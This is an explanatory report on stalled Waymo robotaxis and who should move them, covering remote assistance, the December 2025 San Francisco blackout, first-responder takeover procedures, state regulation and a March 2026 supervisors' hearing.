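# First responders and stuck Waymo robotaxis: who should move them, and who should pay

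## How a robotaxi gets stuck and who can move it

Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stop in the street, and when nobody can restart one remotely, a police officer or firefighter has at times climbed in and driven it away. In March 2026 Alan Wong, a member of San Francisco's board of supervisors, said that first responders should not be "AAA roadside assistance". The argument over who should move the robotaxis, and who should pay, has since reached state law and Congress.

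Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026 it served six US cities with more than 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 paid rides a week, according to a company letter that Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published. By November it was running in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The best recent guide to the fleet's size is a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars, which *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported in June.

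### Why the car stops

Engineers cannot prepare a driving system for every situation it will meet. Understanding AI's 2023 article *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes how the industry handles this. When the software cannot make sense of a scene, the car stops and waits for instructions. This usually works well, because a stationary car won't run anyone over and only irritates a few drivers behind it. But a sudden stop can itself lead to a crash. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, braked hard for a bag blowing in the wind, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Stopping can fail altogether at a fire or a shooting, where a car standing still in the road is itself a hazard.

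Human drivers meet the same surprises but seldom get stuck for minutes. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, said in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation" and that machine learning performs worst in those situations. Waymo's cars meet more of them as the company expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) linked the company's spread to new cities with events that its cars "have no script to handle".

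For example, Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the software may also send a request for a person to confirm that the car can go. The car then waits for the reply, which "usually happens promptly", as Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in January. When requests arrive faster than people can answer them, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, cars wait at junctions for their turn to get a reply.

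A Waymo can also stop because a tire goes flat or a part fails. If a police car pulls up behind it with its lights flashing, the Waymo should pull over and stay there until the traffic stop ends. After a collision, the car brakes to a stop and alerts Waymo's staff.

The CPUC requires companies to report each "stoppage event," which it defines as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo has objected that confirming the help was necessary requires reviewing each case by hand, and that the total can include routine delays such as a congested merge. The threshold also excludes shorter stops, even when a car blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds.

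### One stop, stage by stage

Suppose a Waymo turns into a street where a fire engine is blocking the lane. The car stops, and its software sends a request to remote assistance, a team of off-site workers who give the cars advice or confirmation. A worker might draw a path around the engine. The software checks that path against current sensor data and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. A reply takes seconds on average, Waymo told Markey, and in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the problem before the reply arrives. Waymo withheld the number of requests as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot work out what share of stops remain unresolved after this stage.

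If advice does not free the car, or if a firefighter is already at the window, Waymo's Event Response Team takes over. Its members are Waymo's most senior remote workers, and they handle collisions, police and towing. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), the manual for its Jaguar cars, the team talks to the first responders at the scene, confirms that the car will remain stopped, and explains how to disconnect its power or take control of it.

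Waymo can also send a roadside crew to drive the car. On its help page for riders, Waymo promises that someone in a yellow safety vest will arrive "within a few minutes", unlock the doors from outside and drive the passenger to the original destination. The crew may first work with police to put traffic cones around the car. The help page is undated and gives no data on actual arrival times, which presumably vary with traffic and the distance to the nearest crew.

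Some cars need a tow truck. When an airbag opens, the Jaguar's electric propulsion shuts off, and neither a crew member nor a police officer can drive it. Waymo recommends a flatbed because towing the car on its own wheels, or with one end lifted, can cause serious damage. The electrical system must stay on, the smart key must stay inside the car, and the tow operator must release the transmission from park before towing.

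First responders have no fixed place in this order. They often arrive before anyone from Waymo, sometimes because the emergency they came to deal with is what stopped the car. Even a five-minute wait for a crew, which is quick for a breakdown service, is far too long for an ambulance, so whoever is already there has to move the car. A manual retrieval is a removal by anyone on the spot, whether a company worker, tow operator or first responder, so a city can't tell from the number of manual retrievals alone how many its own employees carried out.

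### What a remote worker can make the car do

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates a car in real time. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey in the February letter that the company has never done this. Its remote assistance staff can respond to queries from the software and propose a path. They can also unlock the doors, lower the windows and speak to people in the cabin. They cannot turn the steering wheel or press the accelerator, and if the software classifies every proposed path as unsafe, the car stays where it is.

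McNamara argued against remote driving mainly because of the delay. A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a worker at one of Waymo's US centers, and 250 milliseconds if the worker is at a center abroad. With remote driving, the image would have to reach the driver and the command would have to reach the car, which would take 300 milliseconds from a US center. A car going 25 miles an hour travels 11 feet in that time. The delay is tolerable when workers only give advice, because the software still steers and brakes.

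The argument is much weaker at walking pace, because a car going 2 miles an hour travels less than a foot in the same 300 milliseconds. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving at that speed. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. McNamara described it only as a safeguard for high-speed roads and gave no reason why a similar tool could not be used on city streets, where a car blocking a fire engine may need to move only a few yards.

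All of this is Waymo's description of its own work. The certification firm TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance program in 2025 and spent several days at one of its sites. Waymo reports that the auditors found the program consistent with industry best practice, including in how it distinguishes assisting from driving.

About 70 of these workers, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any given time on February 17, 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. There was one worker on duty for every 43 cars in the 3,000-car fleet, though the whole fleet is never on the road at once. McNamara gave Markey the worker and fleet numbers in a letter but declined to give an operator-to-vehicle ratio, calling it confidential. Waymo has since expanded from six cities to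 15 metropolitan areas, so the number on duty has probably risen.

The half of the workers based in the Philippines drew most of the attention in Washington. Senator Edward Markey's office had asked seven companies 14 questions, including where their remote workers are based, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, replied that all of its remote workers are in the United States. Location matters less for stuck cars than it may seem, because Waymo's overseas workers do not take the complex cases, and a police officer who calls about a car in the road should reach someone in Arizona or Michigan. The total number of workers is a more serious worry. Seventy people can serve thousands of cars if requests are rare and take seconds, as Waymo says, but they are too few when one event stops many cars at once.

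### Taking over the car

A manual takeover means switching off the automated driving system so that a person in the driver's seat can drive. The first step in Waymo's guide for first responders is to contact the company. They can call its toll-free, 24-hour emergency line or scan a QR code on either front side window to reach the same staff. From inside the car, they can press any disengage button on the steering wheel to start a call in the cabin. Waymo asks callers for their agency, the license plate and the location. Under rules California approved in April 2026, companies must respond to such calls within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

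Next, the responder makes sure the car will not drive away. The simplest way is to open a door and leave it open, because the car does not drive itself while a door is open. If the doors are locked, Waymo's staff can unlock them remotely. If there is no time for that, the guide advises breaking a window.

The responder then asks the staff to authorize manual mode and may have to prove their identity. Until the staff authorize it, the gear selector, parking brake and start-stop button do not respond to anyone in the seat. The responder can check that the switch has worked by trying to change gear. If the gear changes, the automated system is off and the car drives like any other Jaguar.

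So a police officer cannot simply get in and drive the car away. Each takeover needs the company's consent, given over a phone connection while the road stays blocked. The lock presumably exists to stop strangers from driving off with the cars, but it leaves responders with only crude methods when the call fails. They can cut the cables of the 12-volt battery under the hood, which makes the car safe to work around but harder to move, because nobody can take it out of park without 12-volt power. If they cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, the guide permits them to clear the road by any "appropriate means", but warns that this will probably damage the sensors.

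In early 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios used a bystander's video to time how long police took to move the car. An officer scanned the QR code and was in the car about 30 seconds later, then took nearly another minute to switch off the system and drive into a nearby garage. This is close to the best case, because the officer knew the procedure, had a phone to hand and got an answer at once.

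Waymo planned for police officers and firefighters to drive its cars away and taught them this procedure. It says on its page for first responders that it has trained more than 35,000 of them in person, at over 150 agencies. Local forces have passed the steps on to their own officers, as the Culver City Police Department (2024), near Los Angeles, did in a training bulletin. The dispute is over how often first responders should have to move the cars and who should pay for it.

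### Who gives permission

California cities have little direct power to reduce the number of stuck robotaxis on their streets, because two state agencies decide whether the cars may operate. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the driverless cars and approves where and in what conditions they may run. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits them to carry passengers and reviews the company's passenger safety plan. A recent Waymo expansion went through both agencies. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger territory that includes San Diego and Sacramento. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo then asked the CPUC to accept an updated safety plan, which the CPUC approved on August 14, 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Neither agency needed the consent of the affected cities.

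The state can also withdraw permission. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after the company's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). San Francisco has no comparable power. When Waymos made the city's traffic worse on July 4, 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie took the matter to the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The city does have some control at its international airport, which it owns, because each airport authority issues its own permits.

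Texas divides authority similarly. A 2017 state law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles on their own. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that the state now requires companies to have a license and an emergency response plan. The federal government has a narrower role. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety, including recalls, but does not license taxi services.

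The city pays the firefighter who moves the car, but the state sets the terms on which the car may operate there.

### A short history: San Francisco in 2023

The complaint dates back to when Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise both ran driverless cars in San Francisco. In 2023, Forbes reporter Cyrus Farivar obtained the fire department's internal memos about the cars through a records request. According to Understanding AI, the memos record at least 68 times the cars got in the way of first responders or otherwise alarmed them. Cars blocked narrow roads, forcing fire trucks to detour. A few parked in front of fire stations with the trucks inside, and a couple of Cruise cars drove over hoses.

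The two companies had driven more than four million miles in the city that year, or roughly 60,000 miles per report. Nobody had an equivalent figure for human drivers, and two emergency physicians told the newsletter that people get in the way of ambulances fairly often. Miles are also a poor measure, because they don't show how a car behaves on the rare occasions when it meets a fire truck. Still, the growth in mileage explains why the problem grew. By February 2026 Waymo alone drove four million miles every week. At the 2023 rate, that would produce nearly 70 such reports a week, so the cars would have had to improve a great deal for fire departments to notice no change.

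The evidence is weak in the best-known case of robotaxis blamed for delaying an ambulance. On August 14, 2023, a city bus with a human driver struck a pedestrian, Sammy Davis, who died after reaching the hospital. According to a fire department memo, two stalled Cruise cars delayed the ambulance. Cruise's video contradicted the memo's claim that the cars had blocked two lanes, and the department later said its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise. One car did stay in place for more than six minutes, and a fire truck had to back up to let the ambulance around it.

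Darius Luttropp, then the fire department's deputy chief of operations, asked the companies for a way to take manual control of a stalled car, a way to talk to remote staff without leaning through a window, and automatic notice of emergencies to avoid. Waymo replied that manual takeover already existed and that it was working on the other two requests. Luttropp also objected to any procedure that needed a cell phone, because the department did not issue phones to its crews. The steering wheel buttons don't require a phone, but crews can use them only after getting into the car. Waymo was slow to add the outside speaker. A San Francisco police official later told the Police Executive Research Forum, a research organization for police leaders, that Waymo's cars still did not allow two-way speech with people outside.

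On August 18, 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. That October, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had also operated in Austin, where Waymo "kind of took the market", according to Lieutenant William White of the city's police. He told the Forum that most of the department's trouble with Waymo now comes from blocked traffic, opportunistic driving and inconsistent responses to officers' hand signals.

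## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymos that stopped abruptly at the dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of the intersection, and drivers had to swerve around them.

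One police officer or one roadside crew can handle a single stuck robotaxi. The blackout stranded many at once, on a day when the city's dispatchers and firefighters were already busier than usual. It is also better documented than most incidents, because the CPUC sent Waymo written questions and both the company and the city filed answers.

### Hour by hour

In the timeline it gave the CPUC on January 30, 2026, Waymo said the first signals went dark at noon. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* put the start of the outages at about 1:09 PM and their peak two hours later, so probably only a few signals were out at noon. Waymo said its cars crossed the dark signals without notable trouble for the first few hours.

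At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back to its depots because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept the service open. At 4 PM, its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars were still serving the city, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Mass Transit's reprint of the Chronicle's report.

Waymo acknowledges trouble from about 5 PM. Requests to remote assistance rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. At 5:46 PM Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, that one of the cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depots.

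In March, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told a committee of the city's supervisors that the company had not immediately canceled trips in progress and paused the service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The company also learned around the time of that delay that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

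Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the streets. Reports to the city about robotaxis peaked from 6 to 8 PM, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the CPUC for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments. At 8:24 PM Mawakana texted Lurie that "all locations are clear" and that her teams had cleared them before 7 PM, and she apologized that nobody had told him. Her message and the city's records can both be right, because she was responding to a list of locations the mayor had sent and added that her teams were still finding new ones.

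Waymo resumed service on Sunday, except where the power was still out. Tow truck operators said they had spent hours towing Waymos before service resumed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

### What the 1,593 stops were

At some point between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. In over 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. The rest ended in manual retrieval, and Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had switched out of automated driving and moved.

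Many accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", and Local News Matters also reported that more than 1,500 vehicles became inoperable. That cannot be right, because only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, and the company's whole San Francisco fleet was about 1,000 cars at the time. The average was just under two stops per car if all 829 stopped, and higher among the cars that did stop if some never did. Waymo has not published the number of separate cars involved. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the local television reporter Frances Wang (2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

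The number of manual retrievals has been similarly distorted. Four percent of 1,593 is just under 64, so "over 96%" means at most 63 retrievals, but SFCTA reported "at least 63". Waymo's total also includes cars that had already parked out of the way of traffic and that a crew later collected.

Waymo argues that even the correct figure overstates its cars' effect on traffic. Some of the cars were waiting in congestion caused by the outage, or had stopped because of other people's erratic driving, rather than at dark signals. The company also repeated its general objection that the measure counts routine delays, such as a wait behind a stationary vehicle.

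These are fair objections, though photographs from that evening show that the "stationary vehicle" was sometimes another Waymo. A car trapped that way is part of the company's effect on traffic even if it behaved perfectly. The count also treats a stop of two minutes and ten seconds the same as one that blocks a bus for 41 minutes. To judge the effect on traffic, the city would need to know how long each stop lasted and where it happened.

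Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days after the blackout, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If only a quarter of the 1,593 stops took place at dark signals, there was about one long stop for every 18 crossings. The quarter is a guess, but long waits at dark signals would be rare only if the true share were very small.

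### How the backlog grew

Experts first suspected that the blackout had knocked out cellular service and cut the cars off from remote assistance. Waymo says the connection worked, but too many cars requested confirmation at once. The later figures fit Waymo's account better, because most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, and a car with no connection could not have received a reply. The figures do not rule out patchy service in some places.

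A small overload is enough to cause long waits. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 70 remote workers are on duty, roughly the number Waymo reported two months later for its operations worldwide, and that each clears a request every 30 seconds. Together they handle 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute, nearly every car gets a quick answer. At 160 a minute, the workers fall behind by 20 requests every minute:

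| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | almost none |
| 5 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 15 | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |

After 15 minutes, a car sending a new request waits more than two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage event. This happens even though demand is only 14% above what the staff can handle and they are working promptly and without mistakes. If requests then fall to 120 a minute, the staff need another 15 minutes to clear the queue, so cars keep waiting after the surge ends.

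This is consistent with Waymo's timeline, in which the fleet copes for about five hours and then fails within an hour. The example leaves out two opposing effects. A car that is already waiting does not need to request help again at the same intersection, so a real queue would grow more slowly as more of the fleet stopped. But each stopped car also makes the streets around it more confusing, which gives the cars behind it new reasons to request help.

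The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Before Waymo published its explanation, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the queue might have been poorly managed. He had seen companies across the industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. If five Waymos stand in a line and staff answer the fourth one first, that car still cannot move. Someone has to recognize that the first car is blocking the others and deal with it first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as a separate case.

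Waymo told the supervisors that the surge of requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the emergency line, according to SFCTA. That delay made it harder for the city to get the stuck cars moved.

Waymo called the event a "unique challenge". Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now heads a robotics center at George Mason University, disagreed. "This is not an edge case," she told Axios, because California loses power all the time. Waymo's explanation partly supports her. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. It kept this procedure, which depends on a person's attention, as its fleet grew. A large outage was foreseeable, as was the resulting rise in requests.

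### The harm the city recorded

The fire department's dispatch records contain three cases from that day in which a Waymo got in the way of an emergency response.

The most serious incident involved an ambulance. SFMTA reported that dispatchers sent it to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets at 5:14 PM, and that a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called the emergency line at 5:28 PM to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 PM to ask when a roadside crew would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient.

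In Chinatown, firefighters were called to a working fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 PM, and the first unit arrived within four minutes. The Waymo that Lurie texted about delayed a second unit by blocking the whole of Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street. The city sent emergency geofencing messages, which tell companies to keep their cars out of an area, at 5:32 and 5:37 PM. A dispatcher called the emergency line at 5:43 PM and was still on hold ten minutes later. The delay probably did less damage than one might assume from the phrase "blocked firefighters", since one crew was already at the fire, but the second unit had been sent in case the first needed it.

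The remaining case is the hardest to fit into Waymo's account. At 2:20 PM the first fire unit reached the burning substation and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in. Waymo says its cars were having no notable issues with dark signals at that time. The surge in requests and the backlog began at about 5 PM, more than two and a half hours later, so they cannot explain this case. It looks more like the ordinary conflict between robotaxis and fire scenes that San Francisco had complained of since 2023, and a better response to blackouts would not necessarily have prevented it.

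Between about 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, which was a third of the total. The other 30 calls averaged less than three and a half minutes. Even so, every minute on hold took a dispatcher away from other work on a day when 911 operators received 3,978 calls, most of them unrelated to robotaxis, compared with the usual 2,785.

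The line had also failed on June 8, 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency center. Dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Then, too, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. A city can't rely on that method because it works only when the mayor is available and has the right phone number.

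Across the city, SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, stopped Waymos blocked vehicles of Muni, the city's transit system, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers are much higher, because its staff were busy running the service and did not stop to write reports.

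The agency also acknowledged that its figures cannot easily separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage. The streets would have jammed even without Waymos, and Muni and the regional rail system both had to cut service that day. Cars with human drivers still had an advantage. A lawyer for Tesla told the CPUC that the company's ride service, which keeps a driver in the driver's seat, ran without interruption.

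Waymo and the city disagree about how often first responders had to move the cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city documented at least four. The difference may be partly because the city counted until midnight and Waymo until 11 PM. First responders normally need Waymo's staff to authorize a manual takeover, so the company's logs should show how many there were, but Waymo has not published them. Either number is small compared with 1,593. Waiting on the telephone and going around the cars burdened the city more than driving them away did.

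### What Waymo kept confidential

On January 6, 2026, Robert Mason, the administrative law judge who runs the CPUC's proceeding on robotaxi rules, asked how many cars had stopped, for how long, and how this had affected first responders. At a public session three days later, Waymo's lawyer Jack Stoddard described the backlog and mentioned a "small number of instances" in which first responders had disengaged a stopped car or Waymos had briefly stopped in front of emergency vehicles. He declined to give the number of stops or a timeline, and said the preliminary information Waymo had given regulators was confidential.

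Mason asked how a number alone could be a trade secret. According to the transcript in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Stoddard argued that a rival could combine the number of stops with a map of the dark traffic signals and the hours of the blackout to work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet. Mason pointed out that the CPUC had never ruled on this claim, which Waymo makes routinely in its quarterly reports. Some people in the audience laughed at Stoddard's answer, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and the judge asked them to be respectful.

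On January 12, *E-mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-mail Ruling* (Mason, 2026) gave the companies until the end of the month to answer. Any company that wanted to keep an answer secret had to file a motion and a sworn declaration with enough facts to support the claim. On the day of the deadline, Waymo published the number of stops. It called the disclosure voluntary and reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future.

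The disclosure weakens the original argument. Along with the 1,593 stops, Waymo revealed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area. The number of cars shows far more directly than the number of stops how Waymo was using its fleet. If Waymo could publish that figure without harm, it is hard to see why the number of stops needed protecting.

Waymo still gave no locations or durations, although Mason had asked for the durations. It also left out how many requests its staff received and how long the cars waited for replies, so outsiders cannot check its explanation of the backlog against data. The detailed stoppage reports that Waymo files with the CPUC would provide some of this information, but San Francisco cannot see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. The city wants the data for disaster planning, for example to see whether cars tend to get stuck near a fire station.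 In a February 13 reply, reproduced in the labor union SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Waymo said that a city's interest does not override passengers' privacy or a company's trade secrets. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold when and where a car was stuck on a public street, at least if Waymo leaves out who was inside.

### The fixes

Three days after the blackout, Waymo announced that it would send its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It would also revise its emergency procedures together with the mayor's office, and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained.

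The January 30 filing gave more detail about the software. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there then send fewer requests. Both measures address the cause that Waymo identified. In the example above, the company would not need more staff if the cars sent 130 requests a minute instead of 160.

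With fewer checks, the cars make more decisions alone at intersections where a mistake could cause a crash. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought fewer checks were the right choice. He told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. Waymo has some evidence for judging the risk from more than 7,000 crossings in one day. It has not published how often its staff told a car to wait, which would show how much safety the check added.

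The software changes are also specific to dark signals. An earthquake would bring blocked roads, damaged pavement and crowds, so the cars would need help with different problems, and Waymo would need spare staff or a good way to decide which cars to help first. In March, Waymo told the supervisors that it had set up a system for prioritizing problems and given more training to the people who answer the emergency line, but it would not say when it would have more capacity, SFCTA reported. Cooper conceded that "we did not perform well" and promised a communication line that would stay open throughout large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A working line matters more than additional training for first responders, because even a well-trained firefighter has to wait until someone at Waymo answers.

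Waymo made all of these fixes voluntarily, and it wanted such changes to remain voluntary. San Francisco asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. Waymo replied that each company should write a plan suited to its own service and decide what its cars do in an emergency. It did not think the blackout had raised any issue that the CPUC's new rules needed to address.

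Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) returned to the subject when Waymo asked for approval of its updated passenger safety plan. San Diego's transit agency had protested that Waymos could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. The staff set the protest aside because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. But on May 1, 2026, they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The CPUC approved the plan on August 14, six weeks after Waymos again added to gridlock in San Francisco on the night of July 4.

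## The San Francisco hearing of March 2026

On December 22, 2025, two days after the blackout, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a hearing on Waymo's emergency operations. He said the stalled cars had badly hampered the fire department's response to fires, according to KALW's *SF Supervisor calls for hearing on Waymo stoppage* (2025). He formally requested the hearing on January 6. The same day, Alan Wong requested a separate hearing on PG&E, whose substation had burned, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Legislation Introduced at Roll Call* (2026). Wong later co-sponsored the Waymo hearing.

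The board's Land Use and Transportation Committee held the hearing on March 2, 2026, a day after a Waymo blocked the ambulance in Austin. Its chair, Myrna Melgar, presided, members Chyanne Chen and Mahmood attended, and Wong took part as a guest. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026), the witnesses came from the city's emergency, fire, transport and airport departments, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) and Waymo. People filled the chamber and an overflow room.

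Mahmood opened with a video of Waymos blocking streets during the blackout. He compared the cars to Cinderella's carriages, which "can turn into pumpkins at the drop of a hat". The Voice of San Francisco reported that he also admitted at the start that the city "cannot regulate Waymo or any other autonomous vehicle company".

### What the city's witnesses said

Mary Ellen Carroll runs the Department of Emergency Management, whose dispatchers answer the city's 911 calls. She testified that police officers and firefighters were having to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", which her department did not think was tenable. She also described her dispatchers' long waits on Waymo's emergency line, including the 53-minute call. She said that a high volume of 911 calls, for any reason, can slow the response to people in "true life-and-death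 situations".

Carroll's word "default" overstates how often responders drove the cars away during the blackout. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said that roadside crews and tow trucks made 62 manual retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two instances, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Carroll spoke of at least four intersections where police had to help. That help included calling Waymo or a tow truck as well as driving, according to Landymore's *Emergency Responders Say They’re Now Unpaid “Roadside Assistance” for Confused Waymos*, which draws on SFGATE's reporting. This may explain part of the gap between the city's count and Waymo's. "Default" fits better if it means the people who have to act when nobody else does, because the job fell to whoever was standing next to the car when Waymo did not pick up the phone.

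Carroll also said problems with the cars began "almost immediately" as the city lost power. The early incident at the burning substation fits her account better than Waymo's.

Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said crews can call Waymo for help moving a stalled car, but they can't always get through. Sometimes the remote worker can't get the car to move, and then the crew has to move it. At one scene, he said, firefighters were already working when a Waymo entered the area that the city had told companies to avoid. A firefighter had to leave other duties to deal with the car in person, Wang reported.

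### The officials' argument, step by step

Taken together, the officials' statements amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. First responders' time is scarce, and the city reserves it for emergencies.
2. A company that removes the driver removes the person who would have moved the car.
3. The company can supply someone else to move it.
4. So the company should supply that person, and first responders should not have to do the work.

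Waymo did not dispute that responders' time is scarce. The city does not reserve that time entirely for emergencies, because police officers also direct traffic and deal with ordinary cars that break down. The complaint is strongest when a responder has something more urgent to do, as Rabbitt's firefighter did, and weaker when an officer loses a few minutes moving a Waymo on a quiet afternoon.

Nobody knows how many cases are urgent. San Francisco told the CPUC in February that its records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how the cars had affected emergency response. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the fire department later said that it had 31 internal reports of incidents with driverless cars. He did not say what period they covered. The fire chief, Dean Crispen, said in July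 that such incidents "frequently" require firefighters to deal with the car directly, according to KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026). Thirty-one reports would be few for several years of operation, but crews may not report every incident, such as having to squeeze past a Waymo on the way to a fire.

The lack of a driver matters most when the car is working but its software can't decide how to proceed. A taxi driver who blocks a fire engine can back up when a firefighter shouts. Hector Castellanos, a driver and a leader of the California Gig Workers Union, said at a rally before the hearing that drivers "know what to do when there is an outage". In more than 96% of the blackout's long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so Waymo can argue that its software almost always does this part of the driver's job. But each of those stops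 lasted at least two minutes, and most human drivers would have crossed a dark junction much faster.

Human drivers also don't all get stuck for the same reason at once. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco Firefighters Local 798, has seen Waymos traveling in a line where the first one gets confused and "the rest turn into paperweights", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). After a mechanical breakdown such as a broken axle, a human driver can't move the car either, but can call a tow truck and wait with it.

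On an ordinary day, Waymo's roadside crews can probably move stuck cars in place of first responders. During the blackout, they were too slow in some of the cases that mattered most, including when a car held up an ambulance.

The idea that Waymo could partner with delivery companies such as DoorDash for ad hoc help with stalled cars also came up during the supervisors' questioning. Couriers are already spread across the city, so one might be closer than a roadside crew. But a courier would be stuck in the same traffic and would need Waymo's authorization to drive the car. Melgar said the next day that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster, which seems right given the evidence from December.

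Even a much larger roadside crew could not always arrive before the ambulance. At most, the officials' argument shows that Waymo should move the car whenever the people at the scene can wait, and should have enough staff to keep the wait short.

In March, no California law required Waymo to do even that. Driverless car companies did not have to send anyone when their cars crashed or blocked a road, according to Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the state's cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. The officials therefore appealed to fairness, and Waymo conceded much of the point. Both sides agreed that there was an "overreliance" on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to SFCTA. Waymo's representatives also acknowledged the officials' view that removing the cars was not the city's responsibility. The two sides still disagreed about how many people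 Waymo would provide, how quickly they would come, and whether anyone could hold the company to its promises.

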